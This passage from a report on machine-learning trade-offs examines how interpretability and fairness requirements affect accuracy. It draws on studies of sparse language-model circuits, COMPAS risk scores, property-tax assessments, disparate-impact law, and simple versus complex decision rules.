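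How much accuracy the concept model lost depended on the task and on how the researchers trained it. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network misidentified about 17.5%. The concept model misidentified about 20% when its two parts learned together and about 24% when they learned separately. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the concept models did at least as well as the ordinary network. The results probably differed because the X-ray concepts captured nearly everything relevant to the grade, whereas a list of bird features leaves out some of what distinguishes similar species. Concept models also take more work to build, because someone has to label the concepts in the training images.

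Results on text are similarly mixed. In 2025, Pranjal Atrey and colleagues compared how well interpretable and black-box models infer a customer's rating from the text of a review. They gave each model an interpretability score, including models made of several parts. Performance generally improved as interpretability fell, but sometimes a more interpretable model was the better choice. The score depends on judgements about how interpretable each component is, so the general trend is more reliable than the exact relationship between interpretability and performance.

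In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off directly in language models. Each unit in an ordinary language model connects to very many others, which makes it difficult to trace how the model produces a particular word. The researchers trained small models while forcing most of the connections to be zero. They then chose simple tasks, such as deciding whether text in computer code should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and for each task removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. The part that remains is called a circuit, and smaller circuits are easier for a person to follow.

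The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well overall. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models made better predictions with equally simple circuits. The researchers struggled to keep circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of active connections, far fewer than a commercial language model has. They estimated that their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

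## Does making a model fairer make it less accurate?

Making a model fairer can reduce its accuracy, but the loss is often small, and some changes improve both. The result depends on the fairness measure, how good the existing model is and whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted. Many researchers expect a loss. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) states that improving one fairness measure usually lowers accuracy or violates another fairness measure. Conflicts between fairness measures are harder to avoid than losses in accuracy.

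### Why a fairness requirement can cost accuracy

A fairness requirement, like an interpretability requirement, rules out some models. It lowers accuracy on the same data only if it rules out the most accurate model.

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 loan applicants, 80 people in group 1 and 60 in group 2 would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 140 people. If the lender must approve the same share of each group, it has to make at least 20 mistakes. It can reject 20 people in group 1 who would repay, approve 20 in group 2 who would default, or combine the two. The highest possible accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 90%.

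Few real models come near that limit. The decisions in the earlier example were 87% accurate and had a 14-point gap in approval rates, so a more accurate set of decisions with no gap must exist. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version of this. They score a model by its utility, TPR − λ × FPR. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves, and λ sets how heavily the second counts. Suppose group 1 has the higher base rate. Then a set of decisions with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the lender's current utility is no higher than

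U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and b₁ and b₂ the base rates. With λ = 1, the threshold in the example is 0.86, while the lender's utility is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The proof shows that different base rates alone seldom force a choice between accuracy and equal approval rates. It assumes knowledge of who will repay, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a model that achieves both. On real datasets, Laufer and his co-authors found that the limit set by base rates mattered only at extremely high accuracy.

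### When the cost is small

A real lender has only probabilities of repayment, and closing a gap means reversing some of the decisions those probabilities favour. How much accuracy this loses depends on which applicants' decisions are reversed. If an applicant has a probability *p* of repaying, reversing the decision more likely to be correct adds |2*p* − 1| expected errors. That is 0.9 for someone with a 95% chance of repaying but only 0.04 for someone with a 52% chance.

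Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500. It approves 50 more people from one group, each with a 45% chance of repaying. That group's approval rate rises by ten percentage points, and the lender makes about five more mistakes, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) used this calculation to look for the fairest decisions within the Rashomon set of almost equally accurate models. They used three standard datasets: German credit records (1,000 people), the Adult income data (46,443) and the Heritage Health data (184,308). They estimated the probability of the outcome for each person, then narrowed the gap in selection rates by reversing the decisions that would reduce accuracy least. Closing the gap completely lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the German and Health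 data, and by slightly more than two points on Adult.

A developer who picks an accurate model without looking at fairness is unlikely to get this result. Models that Dai and colleagues drew at random from the same set were much less fair than its fairest model. Drawing many models and keeping one of the fairest helped on some datasets. On the German data, when accuracy was allowed to drop by up to two points, one of the fairest models drawn had a gap 46% smaller than the most accurate model's.

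These figures show what is possible under generous conditions. Dai and colleagues treated any list of yes-or-no decisions as a model, including lists that no ordinary training method would produce. They measured accuracy and fairness using estimated probabilities rather than recorded outcomes. Their search also used group membership to decide which decisions to reverse, and legal scholars disagree about how far US law allows that.

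Better data can also make a model fairer without making it less accurate. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women because the lender's files contain less information about women's finances. With those files alone, the lender may be able to equalise the error rates only by making worse predictions for men, which is called levelling down. If adding records of rent payments lowers the error rate for women to 12%, the model becomes both fairer and more accurate.

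A fairer model sometimes only appears less accurate, because the recorded outcomes are biased. For example, 60 of 100 women in a firm might do good work, while their managers rate only 50 of those 60, and none of the other 40, as good. A hiring model that imitates the managers scores 100% on these records. A model that correctly identifies all 60 scores 90%, because ten of its correct answers disagree with the records. Anyone who relied on these scores would wrongly conclude that making the model fairer had reduced its accuracy by ten percentage points.

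Lenders can see whether applicants repay only if they approve their loans, so they cannot directly check a model's accuracy for the applicants they turned away. Those may be the people a fairer model would approve.

### Fairness measures that conflict with one another

Even a developer willing to give up accuracy cannot satisfy every fairness measure. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica correctly reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that Black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate.

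Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Here *p* is the group's base rate of reoffending. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who go on to reoffend. TPR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk.

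Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 400 of them as high risk. Those 400 must be 80% of everyone flagged, so the tool also wrongly flags 100 people, or 20% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 others, or 5%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the tool's high-risk ratings are equally reliable in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders.

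In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates and equal PPV and TPR, the identity gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

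- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
- people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows the conflict. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. If the base rate is 50%, *y* = 1 − *x*. If it is 20%, *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. Two groups with these base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

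All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Making the model less accurate does not resolve the conflict, and the result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement. When the conditions conflict, someone has to decide which one matters most.

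### Small costs in four public programmes

The purpose of a programme often suggests which measure to choose. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue that when a programme offers help, the error that matters most is missing people in need. For decisions that punish, such as refusing bail, wrongly flagging someone matters more.

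They studied four cases in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or projects:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings and other shared housing in San Jose, California;
- support for 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out in one region of El Salvador;
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their target on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

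The first three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme based on public data. Rodolfa and colleagues measured performance by precision, the share of those selected who had the predicted problem, and fairness by comparing the share of people in need whom the programme would reach in each group. All the original models produced large gaps between groups. In Kansas, that share was about 50% higher among white people than among others, and in El Salvador the disparity between pupils of normal age and those old for their grade was as high as 250%.

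The researchers used a simple remedy, setting a separate score threshold for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of people in need in each group without changing the total number of places. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on the next. The gaps between groups shrank substantially. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A more elaborate approach, choosing the best model for each group separately, did no better and was less reliable for small groups.

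Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps explain the result. When a programme can reach only the highest-scoring people, many of those just above and just below the cut-off need help, so swapping some of them reduces accuracy only slightly. Accuracy might fall more in a programme with more places, or where the data predict much less well for one group. Their evidence covers one fairness measure in programmes that offer help, and does not show that a lender or a court could remove a gap between groups with as little loss of accuracy.

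### Property taxes, where accuracy and fairness improve together

In US property taxation, more accurate predictions usually make the tax fairer. Local assessors estimate each home's value, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. Because assessors often know little about a home, their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. For example, they might value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. With a 1% tax, the first owner pays 1.5% of the home's real value and the second pays 0.9%. The tax is then regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share from owners of cheaper homes.

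In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between assessed value and sale price, and fairness by how regressive the assessments were. About 98% of counties had regressive assessments. Counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones.

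Smith and colleagues ran two experiments to see what happens when a county improves its model, because a correlation between counties cannot show this. They trained models on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year.

| | More features of each home | Census data about the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A linear model with three features of the home | A random forest using the county's existing assessment |
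| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other got worse | 1 | 9 |

Both models in each experiment also used the date of sale. The second experiment is the harder test because it starts from the values that counties actually use. It left out states that cap yearly increases in assessments. In most counties, the two measures did not both change significantly. Where they did, both nearly always improved. The census data did not include race, yet assessments fell on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

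Nothing guarantees this pattern. Under one pair of measures, if two models have the same average prediction, the change in fairness is proportional to

(rise in the variance of predictions) + (fall in mean squared error).

Better information usually spreads the predictions out, giving cheap homes lower values and expensive homes higher ones, so both terms are positive. A new model with a smaller error but much less varied predictions can be less fair than the old one. Correcting only some mistakes can also make a tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct real errors, but the tax becomes more regressive if most of them lower wealthy owners' bills.

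The result is less surprising because perfectly accurate property tax assessments would also be perfectly fair by this measure, whereas a perfectly accurate lending model can still approve very different shares of two groups. Many counties also use crude assessment methods that leave room to improve both accuracy and fairness. Only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models, and about a quarter of respondents cited the difficulty of explaining such models to taxpayers. Smith and colleagues warn that trade-offs may be more common where assessments are already close to the best achievable.

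The sale price is also an imperfect measure of value. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that appraisers value homes in mostly Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicts sale prices perfectly would reproduce that difference. It would still lower the tax bills of many Black owners, because assessors currently tend to value their homes too highly even relative to those depressed prices.

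### Less discriminatory alternatives

If an equally useful model with a smaller disparity exists, US law may treat the disparity as avoidable. Such a model is called a less discriminatory alternative. The idea comes from disparate-impact law, which covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another. It has applied to employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and to housing under the Fair Housing Act. A case has three steps:

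1. The person suing shows that a practice produces a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the need equally well with a smaller disparity.

Courts and regulators have not settled how close the alternative's performance must be to the original model's. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts in employment cases require the alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment regulator has suggested "comparably effective". A model that closes a gap between groups but is half a percentage point less accurate might count as comparably effective but not equally effective.

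It is also easy to build an alternative that only appears better. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the company's old data and every applicant in the new data. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but would be useless to a lender. A flexible model can do much the same by overfitting. By the time of a lawsuit, there may be no unused data left to test the alternative on. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that a court ask whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. Under this test, a simple alternative is easier to defend than a very complex one.

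Two models may look identical during development, and only later applications reveal that one has a smaller gap. It makes sense to use those applications to choose the better model for the future, but it is harder to justify using them to blame the company for its original choice.

Companies might also object that the search is too difficult, but a simple search can help in practice. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But they also show that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. On the Adult data, they retrained a random forest on up to 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the version with the smallest gap on a separate sample. The more versions they tried, the smaller the gap tended to be on new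 data, with no loss of utility.

Whether a fairer model counts as less accurate also depends on the definition. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative model to be at least as accurate as the original for each group separately. This would exclude a model that closes the gap between groups by predicting less accurately for the better-served group, which a requirement on overall accuracy might allow.

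### The position in US law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, declared that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July. It reversed a position of nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August, Berry reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

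It is uncertain whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit against the rule, asking a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

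The change in lending rules does not repeal the employment or housing statutes, and states can enforce their own laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and employment, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), a statement from the National Fair Housing Alliance. A lender that stops looking for fairer models therefore faces less pressure from federal regulators but may still have to defend its choice under state law, or under federal law if the courts reject the new rule.

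## Are simpler models fairer?

A simple model is easier to check for unfairness, but that does not make its decisions fairer. A simplified model usually treats different people alike, which can hide the strengths of able people from a disadvantaged group. In theory, some more complex model would then choose better candidates and more people from that group, though many other complex models would choose fewer people from it. On real data, a simple model's fairness depends heavily on which inputs it leaves out and whether its developers set out to make it fair.

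Many people expect simple models to be fairer, and such models are easier to check. Anyone can read a scorecard with five questions and object to one that stands in for ethnicity, but nobody can do this with a forest of 300 decision trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue more generally that interpretability helps people judge whether a system is fair. But a model that is easier to check does not necessarily make better decisions for a disadvantaged group. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that simplicity itself works against such a group.

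### What a simple rule hides

In their model, applicants compete for a limited number of jobs, loans or college places. Each applicant has a set of features and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A true score measures how good each applicant is. It depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same score whatever their group.

Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that lead to high scores. Let μ(x, A) be the fraction of all applicants who belong to A and have features x. Whenever features x give a higher true score than features x′, the model assumes that

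μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D).

In other words, the higher the true score, the more members of A there are for each member of D.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Applicants in the same cell share the values of some features but may differ in the rest, as in a leaf of a short decision tree, and each is given the cell's average true score. The rule admits applicants from the highest-scoring cell downwards and draws lots if places run out partway through a cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency as the average true score of those admitted, and equity as the share of them who come from group D.

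In one of their illustrations, a college stops reading application essays to simplify its decisions. Suppose 140 applicants have good grades and the college has 70 places. Group A has 60 applicants with strong essays and 40 with weak ones, while group D has 10 with strong essays and 30 with weak ones. An applicant with a strong essay has a true score of 0.9, and one with a weak essay has 0.5. The table compares five rules the college could use.

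| Rule | Average true score | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 0.70 | 28.6% |
| Admit D's 10 strong essays first, then draw lots | 0.715 | 34.1% |
| Put A's 40 weak essays last, draw lots among the rest | 0.78 | 40.0% |
| Ignore essays and rank by group average | 0.74 | 0% |
| Rank everyone by true score | 0.90 | 14.3% |

The lottery is the simple rule, and each of the next two rules beats it on both efficiency and equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule that pools applicants with different true scores is Pareto-dominated. For each such rule, there is another that does at least as well on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

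The proof works by moving a few misplaced applicants. A cell that contains both groups includes the same combinations of features for each, so some of its best applicants come from D. Moving a few of these D applicants into their own cell, ahead of the others, raises both the average score and D's share of the places that the rule fills first. Moving some of A's weakest applicants back has the same effect. The second and third rows of the table show these changes.

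The proof is harder when a rule already uses group membership and each pooled cell contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some applicant from A must then receive a higher score than an applicant from D with the same features. If their shared true score is at least as high as both assigned scores, the new rule moves the applicant from D up. If it is no higher than either, the new rule moves the applicant from A down. If it lies between the two, the new rule puts both applicants in a new cell together.

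### How simplicity can create a reason to discriminate

Their other theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership, as the lottery does. If such a rule pools applicants with different true scores, splitting its cells by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity. Within a pooled cell, A's members have a higher average true score than D's, because the disadvantage exists at every level. After the split, A's part of the cell moves up the ranking and D's part moves down.

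In the example, the average is 0.74 for A and 0.60 for D. A college that cares only about efficiency, and knows applicants' groups but not the quality of their essays, would fill all 70 places from A. This would exclude even the ten applicants from D with strong essays. A college that reads the essays has no such reason to consider group membership, which adds nothing once the college knows the features that matter.

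Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this result to "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants whether they have a criminal record. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in employer callbacks grew significantly where such policies took effect. A leading interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record relied more on race.

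Group membership can even predict whether someone is qualified better than a feature that helps determine it. Suppose an applicant is qualified if they can pass at least two of three tests. Members of A have a 90% chance of passing each test, members of D have a 10% chance, and the two groups are the same size. An employer who wants to hire half the applicants has time to give only one test. If it hires everyone who passes, 91.0% of those it hires will be qualified. If it skips the test and hires everyone in A, 97.2% will be. These numbers are extreme, but the example follows a construction that Kleinberg and Mullainathan use to show that the problem can occur.

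### More complex does not always mean fairer

The improvement theorem guarantees only that some more complex rule improves both quality and fairness. In the last row of the table, the college reads every essay and ranks everyone by true score. Average quality rises to 0.90, but D's share falls from 28.6% to 14.3%. A college that compared only this rule with the lottery would see a trade-off in which the simpler rule was fairer.

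Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss a similar case and call the intuition behind it misleading, because other rules are both more accurate and fairer than the simple one. But a developer has to look for those rules. Replacing a short decision tree with a large forest trained only for accuracy is closer to the last row of the table than to the second or third.

The rules in the second and third rows also treat the two groups differently. Without using group membership, the college in this example cannot beat the lottery on both average quality and D's share of admissions. It can raise average quality only by admitting more applicants with strong essays and fewer with weak ones. Only 14.3% of the strong essays come from D, compared with 42.9% of the weak ones, so this tends to lower D's share.

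The law forbids decisions based on group membership in some settings, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan give several reasons for allowing rules that use it in their analysis. Some groups differ in where they live or which schools they attended, and admissions offices commonly take these differences into account. Lawmakers considering a ban on using a characteristic also need to know the downsides of the ban. These are good reasons to study such rules, but a lender that may not consider sex still cannot use a rule that depends on it.

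The better rule may also have to rely on chance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a rule, slightly outside their definition of a simple one, that no other rule can improve on unless it sometimes chooses at random between identical applicants from the same group. A rule that does this would be hard to explain to an applicant rejected by chance.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The disadvantage condition requires group D's share to shrink at every step up in true score, so a lower average for D is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample with two yes-or-no features, in which the average true score is 0.182 for A and 0.174 for D. The more important feature is more common in A, and the other is more common in D. Yet D's average is higher both among people who have the more important feature (0.825 versus 0.72) and among those who lack it (0.05 versus 0.047).

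This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses within every subgroup. A rule that uses only the more important feature and group membership ranks D ahead of A at each level, and no other rule beats it on both counts. Adding group membership to a rule based on that feature alone also helps D here. Applying the theorems to real applicants therefore requires checking more than the two groups' averages.

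Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that the true scores are known. Real developers have to estimate them from past cases, and a rule with many small cells is more prone to overfitting. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that developers often simplify models to prevent this, and they treat lost equity as a further drawback of simplifying. But they compare the simpler rule with one whose averages are exact.

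Equity in their sense rises whenever D gets a larger share of the places, even if the additional applicants are unlikely to succeed. Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, uses a measure based on errors instead:

unfairness = α × (good applicants from D rejected) + β × (bad applicants from A accepted) + γ × (good applicants from A rejected) + δ × (bad applicants from D accepted).

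The weights α and β apply to errors that hurt D, and γ and δ to errors that hurt A, with α ≥ γ and β ≥ δ. Agarwal proves that any rule that ignores group membership and pools people with different chances of success can be replaced by a more complex rule that is both more accurate and fairer by this measure. The proof again moves a few of D's best applicants ahead of the rest of their cell. It does not need the disadvantage condition, so it covers more populations, but the better rule still uses group membership.

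The choice between these measures can change which method is fairer. In the essay example, if each true score is the applicant's chance of succeeding, the lottery on average rejects 12 members of D who would succeed and accepts 13 members of A who would fail, a total of 25 errors that hurt D. Ranking everyone by true score rejects 15 such members of D and accepts 6 such members of A, a total of 21. If only these errors count, and they count equally, ranking by true score is fairer than the lottery, even though it halves D's share of the places.

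These theorems treat simplicity as a stand-in for interpretability. A linear model is easy to read, but it can give every combination of features a different score rather than grouping people into a few cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such models. They also accept that interpretability may promote fairness in ways outside their model, for example by letting more people help design a rule.

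### What happens when a readable model ignores some inputs

A GAM has one curve for each input, and a sparse GAM makes little or no use of many inputs. That leaves less to read, but the model also treats people alike if they differ only in the inputs it ignores, much as the college does when it ignores essays. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this hurts small groups.

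They compared two versions of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the GAM that performed well in the accuracy comparisons above. The standard version takes each input in turn while building its curves, so it uses all of them. At each step, the sparse version works on the input that reduces error most, and it may never use an input whose information it can get from others. The table shows some results on the COMPAS rearrest data and the Adult income data. Loss is higher when a model gives a lower probability to what actually happened.

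| Data and group | People | Loss, standard EBM | Loss, sparse EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| COMPAS, White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Adult, White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
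| Adult, Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

On COMPAS, the two models perform almost equally well overall, but the sparse one is noticeably worse for Asian defendants. A developer who looked only at the overall loss would miss this gap. It arises because the sparse model tends to give little or no weight to inputs that matter only for a rare group, since they can do little to reduce the overall error. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the standard EBM, the loss on COMPAS rose by 0.1% overall but by 6.1% for Asian defendants.

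The evidence from COMPAS is weak, however, because the dataset includes only 31 Asian defendants and 11 Native Americans, and the Native Americans' results improved. The Adult groups are larger, but percentage changes can mislead because the groups start from different losses. The sparse model raised women's loss by 7.4% and men's by 4.8%, but the absolute increase was smaller for women (0.011) than for men (0.015). Loss rose more for the group labelled "Other" than for White people in both percentage and absolute terms.

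Sparse models can also hide disparities, which weakens the argument that simple models are easier to check. On COMPAS and Adult, the sparse EBM showed little or no effect of race or sex, while the standard one showed much larger effects. The sparse model may have captured the same patterns through correlated inputs, so someone who saw its flat curve for race could wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial disparity. A third GAM, built from smooth curves, was slightly less accurate on COMPAS but showed a strong effect of race.

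Avoiding these problems does not require a black box, since the standard EBM is also interpretable. Chang and colleagues recommend models like it over sparse ones, accepting a longer model to avoid neglecting small groups.

Other experiments also suggest that the effect of leaving out inputs depends on the data. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, describes a study that varied the number of inputs and measured the gaps between groups in selection rates and true-positive rates. The results depended on how group membership, the other inputs and the outcome were correlated. When group membership was correlated with the outcome, using it directly made the model much less fair. Dropping an input can therefore make a model fairer if that input is group membership, but less fair if it would have helped members of the disadvantaged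 group show their strengths.

### Short decision trees with a limit on unfairness

A developer can also build fairness into a simple model from the start. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) set a limit on the gap between groups and searched for the most accurate tree within that limit. Their trees had at most three levels of questions, and so at most 15 nodes, counting both questions and answers. They used the COMPAS, Adult and German credit data and several fairness measures, including equal selection rates and equal error rates.

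They compared these trees with other models, including random forests and neural networks, to which they applied existing methods for reducing unfairness. For a given gap between groups, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the short trees. On the German data, a random forest was about six points more accurate than a two-level tree.

The average covers only the gaps that both kinds of model achieved. The short trees often brought the gap close to zero, which the other methods rarely did. On COMPAS, a neural network was about three points more accurate than a two-level tree, but it had no results at gaps below 15 points to compare with the tree's.

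Jo and colleagues think their method reached such small gaps because it sets a firm limit on them, whereas most of the other methods only push a model towards fairness. The results therefore don't show that the trees were fairer because they were short. A small gap can also come from a poor model, such as one that approves every loan applicant. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the short trees ranged from 55%, which is little better than tossing a coin, to 68%.

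The accuracy figures may slightly understate how well the trees can perform. The search for three-level trees often reached its three-hour limit before it could confirm the best one. On the Adult data, Jo and colleagues trained the trees on only 2,700 people to save computing time, though the results were comparable with those of the other methods.

The study also shows that interpretability is hard to quantify. Jo and colleagues propose "decision complexity", the smallest number of parameters that a model needs to make a prediction. On COMPAS it is 15 for a full three-level tree, 6 for logistic regression and 59,126 for a random forest. But it is higher for an ordinary decision tree (779) than for a neural network (700), even though a person can follow one case through the tree by answering a short series of questions. Jo and colleagues therefore also rated how easily a person could work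 through each model, and rated the tree well above the neural network.

### Assigning unemployed people to job programmes in Switzerland

Making a model fairer can make it harder to understand. Ferry and colleagues point out that many fairness methods transform the inputs so that they lose their ordinary meaning. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to translate the result back into ordinary terms and tests it on Swiss records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in 2003.

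The task was to assign each person to a programme, such as a computer course or a vocational course, or to no programme. Bearth and colleagues estimated how many of the next 31 months each person would work under each option. They called an assignment fair if the mix of programmes was the same for Swiss men, foreign men, Swiss women and foreign women.

Their method replaces each person's earnings, age and degree status with ranks within that person's own group. It then builds a short decision tree from the ranks and converts each threshold back into ordinary units. For example, a threshold at the 33rd percentile of earnings might become 40,000 francs for one group and 25,000 for another. The preferred version also adjusts the programmes' estimated benefits in a similar way.

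The table shows the results for people whose records were not used to build the rules. Cramér's V measures how strongly the choice of programme is associated with sex and nationality, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

| Rule | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black box, adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Short tree using sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
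| Short tree without sex and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Short tree, adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

Before any adjustment, both short trees were much less fair than the black box, making a person's programme depend more on their group. Removing sex and nationality solved only part of the problem. The tree without them could use only age, past earnings and whether a person had a degree, but all three differed between the groups.

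The adjustment removed most of the remaining association while barely reducing average employment. The fair tree reduced average employment by about 0.29 months compared with the unadjusted black box, or nine days over more than two and a half years. Nearly all of that loss came from using a short tree.

In this case, however, changing some of the short trees' choices to make them fairer could hardly lower the average, because the trees gained very little from choosing different programmes for different people. Sending everyone to a computer course, which is perfectly fair by this measure and needs no tree, gave nearly the same result as the fair tree. When Bearth and colleagues counted only employment in later months, the fairness adjustment lowered the average slightly more.

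The rules also assign everyone to a programme, regardless of limits on places and budgets, whereas caseworkers had assigned only about a quarter of these people to one. The study therefore cannot show how well the rules would work if places were scarce, as they are in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model.

A public agency might find parts of the fair tree difficult to defend. The tree first divides people by sex and nationality and then applies different thresholds to each group, so it can send two people with the same age, earnings and qualifications to different programmes. At some thresholds it assigns people partly by chance. It is also longer than an ordinary short tree, because it has a separate set of questions for each of the four groups.

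The average loss was small, but some people were affected more. Compared with the short tree that left out sex and nationality, the fair tree made no difference on average for 90.1% of people, while 5.0% gained and 4.9% lost. Among the 577 who lost, 185 could expect about 2.2 fewer months of work and the other 392 about one month less. Both those who gained and those who lost were on average about six years older than the unaffected people and had earned roughly 27,000 francs before losing their jobs, compared with 44,000 for the unaffected. The adjustment therefore mostly moved benefits from some people with weak job prospects to others in a similar position.

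## Can explanations show whether a model is biased?

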